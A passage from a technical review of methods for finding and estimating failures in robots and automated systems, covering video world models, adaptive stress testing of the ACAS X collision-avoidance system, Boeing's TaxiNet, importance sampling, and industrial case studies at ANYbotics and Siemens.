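| Choromanski and colleagues | Edited scenes in a video model | People choose the kinds of change; a language model filters the safety scenes |
| Seo and colleagues | Random noise in a video model | Automated search for a failure that a person describes |
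| Zhao and colleagues | 25 quantities in a physics simulator | Automated search |

### Invented and hidden failures

Errors in a video model can make a good policy fail. In one video from Choromanski and colleagues, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Such errors may partly explain why their predicted success rates were too low. A search for failures would tend to select these errors, just as it tends to select impossible scenes.

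The opposite error, in which the world model shows a failed action succeeding, is more common in the 2026 studies. In an example from *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), a robot fails to pick up a cup in a physics simulator, but the world model, given the same movements, shows the robot lifting the cup and emptying it. This is probably because robot recordings mostly show successes, so the model's training data includes few examples of what happens after a missed grasp.

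In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five world models on simulated grasps that were slightly misplaced or mistimed. They compared each model with a baseline that repeats the first image. The best model's error in predicting the object's motion was only 10.4% lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline. One reason is that the object and the gripper's fingers fill a small part of the picture, so training penalizes mistakes there only lightly.

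A counterexample search most needs accurate results near the boundary between success and failure. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for small changes to a scene that sharply reduced a policy's success in a physics simulator, then tested seven world models on the same changes. The models understated the effect in 95.2% of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees cut the success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, so a search using any of them would have moved away from the failure. One model predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

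A world model can also predict the success rate roughly correctly but get the causes of failure wrong. In a task of sorting blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of simulator runs and failed at placing a block in 16%. One of the world models predicted 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on it would have tried to fix the placing instead of the grasping.

### Checks against the video model's errors

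The most direct way to check a video model is to give it the movements from a real run and compare its video with the recording. The movements are identical, so any difference comes from the video model and not the policy. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with runs of about two minutes, around 40% of which are failed attempts. The best model on the paper's main robot scored 97 out of 100 for the position of the arms across the camera views, but only 60 for the physical outcome, such as whether the gripper was holding the fruit. Every model's overall score fell as the runs grew longer. Cosmos 3 went from 54 over the first 30 seconds to 27 over the full run, so good results on eight-second runs may not hold for longer tasks.

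Training world models on failures helps them predict failure. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful movements, ran them to see which ones failed, and trained world models on the results. Before this training, a model's prediction looked more like success than failure for 27 of 30 failed attempts by a real robot arm, compared with 10 afterwards. But in one simulated benchmark, the share of successful runs that the model wrongly predicted to fail rose from 31% to 38%. A model can miss fewer failures just by predicting failure more often, so developers should report both kinds of error.

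To find unreliable videos, *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a second network to score each eight-frame clip by how much it is likely to differ from reality. A tester could use such scores to discard doubtful failures before anyone spends time on them. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searches for failures in the world model itself, using realistic starting positions and movements that reliably make its predictions wrong.

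The judge needs checking too. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a vision-language model gave high marks to videos in which almost nothing had changed.

None of these checks replaces repeating the test on the robot or in a trusted simulator. Testers naturally repeat the predicted failures, as Choromanski and colleagues did with the hand and the laptop, and this shows which of them don't actually happen. To find failures that the prediction missed, testers also need to repeat a random sample of the predicted successes.

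## Aircraft systems and the estimation of failure rates

Reproducing a predicted failure on the real system shows that it can happen, but not how often it will. Estimating the failure rate is an important step in aviation certification, so research on aircraft has done more than most robotics research to connect evidence that a failure can happen with estimates of how often it will.

### The most likely path to a near collision

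ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for airliners and other large aircraft. When another aircraft gets too close, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, the system instructs the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. Its developers computed these instructions by optimising against a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold. The testing of ACAS X is a precedent for searching a complex automated system for rare failures, although ACAS X is not a learned robot.

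*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes tests of prototypes that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave the researchers during development. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They had published earlier results in 2015.

Some failures of this kind are always possible, because a pilot can swerve into another aircraft at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. A reinforcement learning algorithm chooses the disturbances, here the pilots' manoeuvres, and receives

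- a fixed bonus R if the simulation ends in a near collision
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the smallest distance between the aircraft
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in situation s.

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which reinforcement learning can maximise. Suppose that a near collision can result from either ten mild turns, each with a probability of 0.5, or a single dive with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If every other step is certain, the turns score 10 × ln 0.5 = −6.9 and the dive scores ln 0.0001 = −9.2, so the search selects the turns. The bonus has to outweigh these penalties, or an ordinary, uneventful flight would score highest.

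The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search couldn't save a promising situation and return to it. Lee and colleagues therefore had the search choose only the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same series of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds up to that point. Monte Carlo tree search, which ForeSee uses to choose parts of a formula, selects which seeds to follow further. A company could use the same method to test a robot that contains another supplier's software, if it can set the seed for all the randomness in the simulator.

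### What the search found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues started from 100 encounters between two aircraft, sampled from a statistical model of US radar data. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. The simulated sensors were perfect, and the pilots always obeyed instructions, five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. With 2,000 simulated flights per encounter, the search found a near collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. In a second experiment with three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters.

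Most of the near collisions needed several unlucky events at once. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so the aircraft that was supposed to climb started from below the other. In some of the three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting coordination messages from the other two. All three then received the same instruction and kept closing in without gaining vertical separation.

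The team also ran the search on two simulators at once, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, the system it was meant to replace. The reward favoured near collisions that occurred with only one of the systems. From 2,700 starting situations each way, the search found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. Several of these paths share a starting situation and may be near copies, so counting the starting situations is more informative. There were 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. ACAS X tends to issue instructions later than TCAS, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

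Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the developers while the design could still change, and the results contributed to the certification case. In September 2018 the standards organisation RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. The developers already knew about the problem with three aircraft and were working on it. Lee and colleagues don't name a design change that resulted from the search alone. The search probably helped most by clarifying the remaining risk, since it showed which near collisions were still possible and how unusual the circumstances had to be.

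Lee and colleagues' search gives a likelihood for each path, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but not a failure rate. The likelihood is a probability density, so its size depends on the units and the number of steps, and a near collision can also happen along countless similar paths. The failure rates for ACAS X came from ordinary simulations of up to 75 million encounters.

### Steering along a runway with TaxiNet

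Researchers have also applied adaptive stress testing to learned controllers. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) tests a small neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft using runway images of only 8 by 16 pixels.

In Boeing's TaxiNet, an experimental system for the same task, a neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its heading angle. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates scenes from a written description, runs them in a simulator and records a robustness value for each run. The Boeing researchers didn't tell their Berkeley colleagues which images they had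 trained the network on, so the Berkeley team couldn't aim its tests at known gaps in the training data.

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Many tests started it further away, so the team relaxed the rule for them. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m during the first 10 seconds and stay there until the end of the 30-second run. If c(t) is the distance from the centreline in metres, this is F[0,10] G (c(t) ≤ 1.5). The tests varied

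- the starting position, up to 8 m to either side and up to 2,000 m along the runway
- the heading, up to 30 degrees off
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
- the type of cloud, out of six
- the amount of rain.

Random sampling was enough to find failures. In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet broke the requirement about 45% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

To find out why, Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness value against each condition. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where another runway crosses it and interrupts the painted markings. Under a clear sky, TaxiNet did well at noon, the brightest time of day, but badly between 2 and 3 pm, which was harder to explain.

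The camera images suggested that the aircraft's own shadow was the cause. It enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and clouds make it much fainter. The team reran the clear-sky tests at different times of day, with and without simulated shadows. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

Fremont and colleagues also reran the counterexamples with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, which showed that the network's estimates had caused all of these failures and that none of the situations was impossible to handle. Tests of vision-language-action models often lack such a check.

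### Retraining TaxiNet

The team then trained new versions of the network on the same number of images as before and tested them on new runs:

| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Trained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Trained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Trained with extra scenes from the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

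Most of the improvement came from training on a wide variety of scenes, without emphasizing failures. This also removed the problems with time of day and clouds. The extra scenes in the last version helped at the intersection, although the aircraft still typically strayed several metres there. Over the rest of the runway, this version did worse than the previous two, probably because the total number of images was fixed and fewer of them showed ordinary stretches.

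Fremont and colleagues also made a comparison that was missing from VLAMotor's repair and from the repair based on edited camera images. They took the network trained on random scenes and trained it further with 20% more images. The network then met the requirement in 85% of runs when the extra images showed more random scenes, and in 82% when the scenes came from a guided search for failures. With scenes from the intersection alone, it did so in 73% of runs, which was worse than before the extra training. The team doesn't report repeating the training, so chance may explain some of the differences.

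Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is a prototype not meant for deployment. The 14% is also specific to their tests, because few real aircraft start taxiing 8 m from the centreline and 30 degrees off course.

### Runs without a failure and the 3/n bound

When a system fails 14% of the time, repairing it matters more than estimating its failure rate precisely. The rate becomes difficult to estimate once the system stops failing in tests.

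If a system fails with probability p in each run, the probability that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, which is approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After 3,000 runs without a failure, a team can say with 95% confidence that the system fails in less than about one run in 1,000.

Showing that a robot fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Each test of the box-packing robot with suction takes 280 seconds, so these runs would take 97 days on one machine or about a day on a hundred. If one run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, and the same demonstration takes about 47,000 runs. Even then the result may not satisfy a customer, since a robot that moves 1,000 boxes a day and fails once in 10,000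 boxes will fail every ten days on average.

The bound on the failure rate holds only if the runs are independent and representative of real use. Thousands of reruns of one scene don't meet these conditions, and neither do tests chosen by a guided search. The count of runs also has to restart after fine-tuning, because the earlier runs tested a different controller.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling corrects for deliberately unrepresentative tests by weighting each failure by p/q, where p is the probability density of the test conditions in use and q is their density in testing. Suppose that an arm fails only when carrying a badly turned box, that it fails in 20% of those carries, and that one box in 1,000 is badly turned. The failure rate in use is then 0.02%. A batch of 1,000 random tests would contain one badly turned box on average and would show no failures 82% of the time.

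Now suppose that half of the 1,000 tests use a turned box:

| | Ordinary box | Turned box |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in use, p | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Probability in the tests, q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight, p/q | 1.998 | 0.002 |
| Tests | 500 | 500 |
| Failures | 0 | 100 |
| Failures × weight | 0 | 0.2 |

The failure share is 10%, but the weighted estimate of 0.2/1,000 = 0.02% is correct. The usual statistical error formula gives a range of about 0.016% to 0.024%.

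That range is far too narrow if nobody knows beforehand that ordinary boxes are safe. By the 3/n bound, 500 ordinary tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, which is 30 times the estimate. A single failure with an ordinary box would have raised the estimate to 0.22%. Importance sampling measures failure rates at known weak points efficiently, but it can easily miss failures in situations that the tests rarely try. Unless there is some other reason to trust the arm with ordinary boxes, showing that it fails with fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them would still take about 30,000 ordinary tests without a failure.

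He and colleagues used importance sampling to evaluate their four-legged robot. In about 120,000 ordinary runs, the original controller would have fallen about 43 times. The same number of weighted runs included at least 681 of its failures, which is much better for comparing two controllers. For their real arm, 50 weighted trials gave a failure rate of 11.2% before the repair and 3.7% after it, with a 95% range of 1.3% to 6.6% for the second figure. They calculated this range by repeatedly resampling the same 50 trials, so it can't account for a heavily weighted failure that didn't occur in them.

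Weights are harder to manage when the disturbances form a sequence, because a run's weight is the product of its steps' weights. If a search makes each of 20 pushes twice as likely as in real use, the run's weight is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A few runs with unusually large weights can then dominate the estimate.

The algorithm in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* estimates failure rates with a neural network that chooses each disturbance according to the system's current state. Ideally, these disturbances would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in real use, but knowing those proportions would require having already solved the estimation problem, so the algorithm approaches them gradually. It keeps a set of runs, generates new ones with the network, tends to replace old runs with new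 ones that are closer to a failure or more likely in use, and retrains the network on the updated set. On four simulated systems, its estimates were more accurate than those of random sampling and older forms of importance sampling.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a surrogate model to reduce the number of simulations needed to estimate how often a neural network fails to detect a runway as an aircraft approaches it. The tests vary the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. After each test, the surrogate, a Gaussian process, predicts the probability of failure for every other approach. The program chooses new tests where the prediction is uncertain, along the predicted boundary between passing and failing, and inside the predicted failing region, where it favours approaches that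 are common in use. It then estimates the failure rate using the surrogate, which takes hardly any computing time.

Moss and colleagues were using the method to support FAA certification of learned components in an autonomous cargo aircraft. A surrogate can cover the space well when only two quantities vary, but with more it could miss a narrow failing region, as Part-X probably did in the ARCH competition.

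### Sampling many different failures

A search that stops at the first or most likely failure leaves the others unknown. Parashar, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based Bayesian Inference for Testing of Autonomous Systems*, instead draw many samples from the whole set of failures. For a situation o with cost c, where a cost above c* counts as a failure, they use Bayes' rule to give it a probability proportional to

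p(o) · exp(−γ · max(0, c* − c)).

Here p(o) describes which situations are plausible, and γ sets how quickly the probability drops as a run gets further from failing. The second factor is 1 for every failed run, however severe the failure, so the sampler does not favor worse failures. Each step combines a move in the direction of rising cost with a random nudge. Momentum from earlier steps helps the sampler leave one group of failures and find another.

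When the task was to place two obstacles on a simulated track, 44% of the sampler's placements caused a failure, compared with 25% of random placements on the track. With a simulated racing car, random placements caused failures slightly more often (11.6% against 10%) and were more spread out. But the sampler found a kind of collision that random tests tended to miss, in which avoiding the first obstacle sends the car towards the second. Parashar and colleagues reproduced this collision on a real vehicle.

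All the controllers in these experiments were conventional. The method doesn't produce a failure rate. The sampler needs only the relative probabilities of situations, so the total probability of failure cancels out of its calculations.

Later work trains generative models to produce failures. The model in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) learns which sequences of sensor errors make a simulated car collide at an intersection, and can then generate new ones for any starting traffic situation. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) connects this approach to failure rates. It scores each generated test by how close it seems to a failure and makes high-scoring tests more frequent. The paper proves that this is a form of importance sampling, and that it produces more failures exactly when failures score higher than other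 runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds error bounds that hold for a limited number of samples.

Failures found in simulation may also not occur on the real robot. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a few real tests to learn where the simulator is misleading. The method first picks situations unlike those already tested, then keeps the ones where the simulator and the real results together predict a failure. In searches of 30 tests each on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, about 20% of the tests showed severe errors in following speed commands, while an older method found no errors that large. This is weak evidence because the experiment had only two repetitions.

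Steps that promote variety among the tests can lower the share that are failures. In an experiment on detecting vehicles in street images, 24% of the full method's tests were at least moderate failures. Without those steps, the share rose to 32%, but the failures were much more alike. A team that wants to know its robot's weaknesses should accept the lower share in return for more varied failures.

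### When the model of everyday conditions is wrong

Every weighted estimate depends on p, the assumed probability of each situation in use. If one box in 100 is badly turned instead of one in 1,000, the arm's failure rate is 0.2% instead of 0.02%. The test results would be the same in both cases, and so would the calculated error range, because it covers only sampling error. If p is wrong, more tests would narrow that range without correcting the estimate.

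The estimated near-collision rate for ACAS X varied more than 100-fold across three sets of simulated encounters. According to FAA data that Lee and colleagues reproduce, the same version had a near collision in 0.017% of encounters in one set, 0.036% in a second and 1.9% in a third. It had fewer near collisions than TCAS in all three sets, by 17% to 54%. Comparisons between two systems are often more reliable than absolute rates because the same assumptions apply to both.

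A model can also get the frequency of particular events wrong. Real pilots receive a traffic alert well before the first instruction to climb or descend, which makes them less likely to manoeuvre suddenly towards another aircraft. The simulator left these alerts out, so Lee and colleagues conclude that such manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts. The conditions for He and colleagues' walking robot are a grid of 10,000 equally likely combinations of bumps and hollows, so its failure rate of one in 2,800 applies to that grid and not to any particular building site or footpath.

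Situations missing from the model are a worse problem, because they have zero probability and no weighting can correct for that. Logs of real operation help, but the 3/n bound applies to them too. If no crushed box appears in 3,000 logged carries, crushed boxes could still make up one carry in 1,000.

The simulator introduces a separate error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes how to correct it by repeating each real trial in simulation under the same conditions. The differences in results show how biased the simulator is, and many additional simulations then narrow the estimate of real performance. If the simulator predicts the real results too poorly, the extra simulations do not improve on the estimate from the real trials alone.

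A supplier can make its estimate easier to check by reporting the failure rate for each condition separately. In the box example, it would report 20% for turned boxes and an upper bound of 0.6% for ordinary ones. A customer whose boxes arrive turned once in 50 carries can then calculate, without repeating any tests, that turned boxes alone will cause a failure in 0.4% of carries.

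## Automated search at ANYbotics and testing by hand at Siemens

Most of the searches described so far were research projects, even when a company supplied the robot. ANYbotics, the Zurich company that makes the four-legged robot ANYmal, made automated search a routine part of developing new software. Siemens tested a vision-language-action model in one of its factories by having people watch the robot and write down what went wrong, without any search. Much of the difference arises because ANYmal avoids solid obstacles, while the Siemens robot handles soft, transparent bags.

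### How Surrealist makes a route harder

ANYmal inspects industrial sites for problems such as leaks and corrosion by walking to set locations and collecting camera images, heat readings or gas measurements. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) tested the software that steers the robot around obstacles. Their search tool, Surrealist, came from earlier work on drones.

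An engineer first writes a seed scene by hand. The pilot used five, each with a goal 10 m ahead of the robot and different obstacles in between: two boxes side by side, two offset boxes, two cylinders, a straight corridor and an L-shaped corridor. Surrealist then moves, resizes or rotates an obstacle and runs the new scene in Gazebo, a robot simulator. The score is the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle during the run, and an evolutionary search looks for changes that lower it. For example, if shifting a box reduces the robot's clearance from 40 cm to 25 cm, the search keeps that change and might rotate the box next.

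In some scenes, it makes no sense to move the obstacles. A standard doorway always has the same width, so the engineers asked for a way to move the robot's starting point instead, so that the robot sees the door from a different angle. Khatiri and colleagues also changed how the tool measures distance. The earlier version treated a drone as a point, but a corner of ANYmal's body can touch a wall while its centre is well clear, so the new version treats the robot as a box.

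A run succeeds if the robot reaches the goal in time without a collision. If the robot gets critically close to an obstacle, a separate safety function halts it, and the run counts as a safety stop, which is a failed mission but not a crash. If the robot doesn't reach the goal in time, the run counts as a timeout.

Khatiri and colleagues treat the navigation algorithms as black boxes and don't say which parts of this software are learned. The experiments at ETH Zurich showed that ANYmal can walk with a learned controller, but the study doesn't identify the controller on the commercial robot. The case is good evidence that a company can use this kind of search. It is only indirect evidence about learned controllers, although the search would work the same way on one.

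### The pilot with two navigation algorithms

In the pilot, Surrealist generated 429 tests against an experimental algorithm (A). Khatiri and colleagues then ran a newer algorithm (B) on the same tests, and finally generated 422 new tests against B. Each cell gives the share of successes, followed by the share of safety stops. The rest should be timeouts.

| Scene | A on tests made for A | B on tests made for A | B on tests made for B |
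|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | 39.2%, 40.5% | 81.1%, 5.4% | 72.5%, 12.2% |
| Offset boxes | 42.1%, 44.9% | 69.2%, 0% | 89.8%, 8.3% |
| Corridor | 37.5%, 39.8% | 75.0%, 12.5% | 64.7%, 11.8% |
| Cylinders | 75.0%, 23.2% | 98.3%, 1.8% | 76.3%, 22.0% |
| L-shaped corridor | 23.1%, 52.9% | 48.1%, 16.4% | 34.8%, 5.6% |
| All | 40.3%, 42.2% | 71.2%, 7.7% | 68.3%, 11.1% |

Algorithm A handled wide gaps but had trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 m. Sometimes it went too close to an obstacle and triggered a safety stop. At other times it did not enter a gap that was wide enough and ran out of time looking for another way around. From this, an engineer knows to work on gap width and to correct two opposite errors.

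The study describes Surrealist as reducing A's success rate to 40.3%, but doesn't report A's success rate on the five seed scenes or on random variations of them. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of the 60% failure rate is due to the search. Two obstacles placed at random with a narrow gap between them might have been almost as hard.

The comparison of 40.3% with 71.2% also favours B, because Surrealist chose those tests to be hard for A. Comparing each algorithm on the tests made for it is fairer, and B is still clearly better, with 68.3% to A's 40.3%. Khatiri and colleagues don't report A's result on the tests made for B, which would have completed the comparison.

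They take B's drop from 71.2% to 68.3% as a sign that the search adapts to each algorithm. The overall difference is small enough to be chance, but the results for individual scenes are stronger evidence. With the cylinders, the percentages imply that B failed one of 56 old tests and 14 of 59 new ones. With the offset boxes, B failed less often on the new tests (11 times instead of 33), but nine of those 11 failures were safety stops, while all 33 old ones were timeouts.

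About two thirds of B's failures on its own tests were timeouts, and in the L-shaped corridor timeouts made up 60% of all runs. The search found these more or less by accident. Because it rewards small distances to obstacles, it should tend to produce safety stops instead. A robot that doesn't enter a gap stays well away from the obstacles and gets a poor score. One engineer later asked for a measure of how close the robot's route was to the shortest possible route. Adding such a measure to the score would let the search target timeouts directly, much as the box-packing search could have scored the position of the placed box instead of the vision error.

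### Retesting each new version

After the pilot, a senior engineer who had not taken part in it led the tool's use at ANYbotics. Over six months, the navigation team used three of the five seed scenes to generate tests against the current release, looking for weaknesses to correct in the next version. They then ran the same tests on four candidates for that version.

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change, usually to check that the change hasn't broken something that worked. It suits search-based testing because finding the hard scenes takes most of the effort, and rerunning them takes no further thought. All eight engineers in the company's survey chose regression testing as a valuable use of the tool, more than chose any other use.

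A fixed set of tests becomes less informative the longer a team works with it. If engineers choose among four candidates by their results on the same scenes, they may pick the one that happens to suit those scenes. In the pilot's cylinder scenes, algorithm B looked almost perfect on the tests made for algorithm A, but a new search showed that it failed about a quarter of the time in slightly different layouts. The walking controllers that withstood one adversary but failed against the next had the same problem. A sensible release check would therefore include the old tests, to catch errors that have come back, and a new search against the candidate.

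Field tests are also still necessary. ANYbotics first develops and tests a feature in simulation, then tries it on real robots at its own facilities and at pilot customers' sites. During field tests of the current release, engineers found two types of failure that were new to them. They asked Khatiri, the tool's lead developer, to build tests around each one so they could study the failures in simulation and check their fixes.

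Somebody has to rebuild the surroundings by hand to turn a failure on site into a seed scene, and three of the eight engineers rated this effort as high. The original drone version of Surrealist could reconstruct a real flight from its log, but the ANYmal version doesn't yet have this feature. One engineer suggested generating scenes automatically from the robot's own depth measurements, which would also provide more realistic obstacles than boxes and cylinders.

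### What the engineers thought of it

ANYbotics keeps the test results from those six months confidential, including the failures found and how the candidates compared. The public evidence for the tool's value in daily use is therefore a survey of eight engineers.

All eight rated the tool as effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, and better than manual design for hard-to-predict corner cases. One said they would not release a new navigation algorithm without testing it in Surrealist. Three engineers reported a significant improvement in efficiency, but four found its efficiency comparable to that of existing methods and saw the automation as the main benefit. Half found the generated scenes more challenging than their usual manual tests.

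The survey has weaknesses. Only three of the eight engineers had used the framework, and the other five knew it from presentations and discussions. All eight watched a 14-minute video about the project before answering. Two of the study's authors work at ANYbotics, so the engineers were rating a project that their colleagues had helped to build. The answers may still be accurate, but high ratings from eight people at one company can't replace a count of the failures that the tool found and manual testing missed.

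One engineer answered that they had never seen a failure that Surrealist hadn't already shown. This seems to conflict with the two new types of failure from the field tests, unless the engineer hadn't seen those or meant something narrower.

Half of the engineers reported no concern about the sim-to-real gap, and the other half reported only a marginal one. That seems reasonable for this task, because whether a robot fits through a gap is mostly a matter of geometry, and the simulator has a detailed model of ANYmal. Their concerns were about sensor noise, moving obstacles and shapes that are too simple. The tests also contain no stairs or ramps, so they leave out some of the places where a company would choose a legged robot over a wheeled one.

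### Packing accessory bags in Erlangen

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot in Siemens' Erlangen factory. The robot takes a transparent bag holding a manual and a connector cable from a pile and puts it into a cardboard box that already contains the main product. Nothing may stick up above the product, because the box has to close flat.

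The team used two robot arms and π0.5, a VLA model that other developers had trained on many tasks. They fine-tuned it on recordings of people steering the arms by hand. About 900 of these recordings came from a copy of the workstation in a Siemens laboratory, where the team decided how to do the task. For example, they gave up shaking the bag to settle its contents because the fast movement was hard to steer consistently and the model has no memory to track repeated motions.

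The main dataset came from the factory itself, where the team had about two weeks. It contains 2,535 episodes, or about ten hours of recordings. The team made the task harder in three rounds:

1. The bags lay within easy reach, with their contents settled at one end, and there were fewer of them (693 episodes).
2. Some bags lay so that the robot had to move them before it could grasp them safely (199 episodes).
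3. All restrictions were gone, as in production (1,401 episodes).

The other 242 episodes showed how to recover from mistakes such as a failed grasp. After each round, the team fine-tuned the model again and tested it, and they moved on only when it succeeded at least 70% of the time.

For the final evaluation, the robot emptied a bin of 30 bags three times, with one minute per bag. The team removed the bag at the end of each attempt, whatever the outcome. They wrote a short description of every failed attempt in the second and third trials, which had no restrictions, and sorted these descriptions into types.

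Zhu and colleagues say that the final success rates did not meet expectations, but they don't publish them. The rates can be guessed from their breakdown of failures by type. Where they list the trials separately, each type makes up 23% or 7.7% of a trial's failed attempts, which matches three or one out of 13. Thirteen failures with 30 bags would mean a success rate of about 57%. The percentages would also fit 26 failures per trial and a success rate of only 13%, though that would be a surprisingly steep fall for a model that had to reach 70% in the earlier rounds.

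Either way, a search algorithm would have been little help in finding failures, because an ordinary bin of bags produced plenty. The team needed to know why the failures happened.

### Which of these failures a simulator could have exposed

The most common failure was that part of the contents remained on top of the product. Some failed attempts involved several errors, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column is an estimate of what a simulator would need to reproduce each type of failure.

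| Failure | Share of failed attempts | What the simulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Contents left on top of the product | 65% | A soft bag with a loose cable and manual that can catch on each other |
| Several bags lifted at once | 23% | Soft bags, and realistic images of overlapping transparent plastic |
| Bag not fully inserted | 15% | For blocked camera views, only solid shapes and the camera positions |
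| Poor or failed grasp | 15% | Rough bag shapes for the depth and angle of the grasp, realistic contents for the rest |

A standard simulator would do badly on the first two rows. In one failure the team observed, the small plastic hook on the cable's plug caught on the manual and kept the cable from sliding into the gap. To reproduce that, the simulator would need the exact shape of the hook, the stiffness of the manual and the friction between them inside a flexible bag. The bag task involves friction, material deformation and sensor noise, all of which *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, lists among the causes of differences between simulated and real performance.

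Transparent plastic causes a separate problem because the robot has to see where one bag ends and the next begins, and the only clues may be faint reflections and creases. The search would miss real failures if the simulated images made these edges too clear, and would report failures that don't exist if the images made them too faint. Image editing or a video model might produce more convincing bags than a conventional simulator, but a video model is least reliable at predicting what happens on contact, which determines whether the cable falls into the gap.

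A much less realistic simulation could have exposed other failures. Zhu and colleagues trace a large proportion of the failures to cameras that had a poor view of the objects. The wrist camera, for example, viewed the space for the bag at an extreme angle, and much of its view was blocked. A simulation with solid boxes and the right camera positions could have revealed these poor views before anyone recorded an episode. A search could also have varied the camera's position to find the best view of that space. The team suggests using the second arm's camera for an extra view.

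Searching on the real workstation would also have been possible. An attempt takes at most a minute, less than the 280 seconds the simulated box-packing robot needed for each test with suction. A simulator is still easier to run at night or in a hundred copies, and nobody has to refill the bin. But with a few dozen real attempts, a team could vary the number of bags and how they lie, using a surrogate model to choose the next arrangement.

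Some of this information was available without more tests. Every trial began with a pile of 30 bags and ended with one bag, so the order of the failures would show whether the robot mainly lifts several bags at once when the bin is full. If it does, the factory could put fewer bags in the bin. Zhu and colleagues report the failures by type but not by how full the bin was.

Siemens had already made some changes of this sort by installing light panels and fixing the positions of the box and the bin, so the robot no longer had to cope with variations in lighting or position. Removing a source of variation is often easier than testing for it when a robot does one job in one place. ANYbotics doesn't have this option, because its customers decide what obstacles are in ANYmal's path.

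### What a company has to build first

Adapting the search tool to ANYmal took the lead developer three months at about 80% of his time, plus regular meetings with ANYbotics engineers. The work added only about 600 lines of code to the two existing programs, Surrealist and the test bench that runs its scenes. Most of the effort went into building the interface to ANYmal's software, restructuring the programs and testing. The pilot's search ran on a laptop, so computing power wasn't an obstacle.

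These figures leave out the largest item, a simulator with a detailed model of the robot and its sensors, connected to the real control software. ANYbotics already had one. A company without one would have to spend much more, and for the Siemens bags it might still not get usable results.

The requirement also has to be measurable by a program. This was easy for ANYmal because the simulator provides the positions of the robot and the obstacles. The Siemens requirement, that nothing may stick up above the product, is just as clear, but a person checked it by eye. A program could calculate a robustness value by subtracting the height of the bag's highest point from the height at which the box closes. In a real factory, it would have to measure the bag's height through transparent plastic, which depth cameras often detect poorly. Pressing the lid down and checking whether it lies flat might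 be simpler. Zhu and colleagues describe their evaluation as slow and want to automate it and to score each step of the task as well as the final result.

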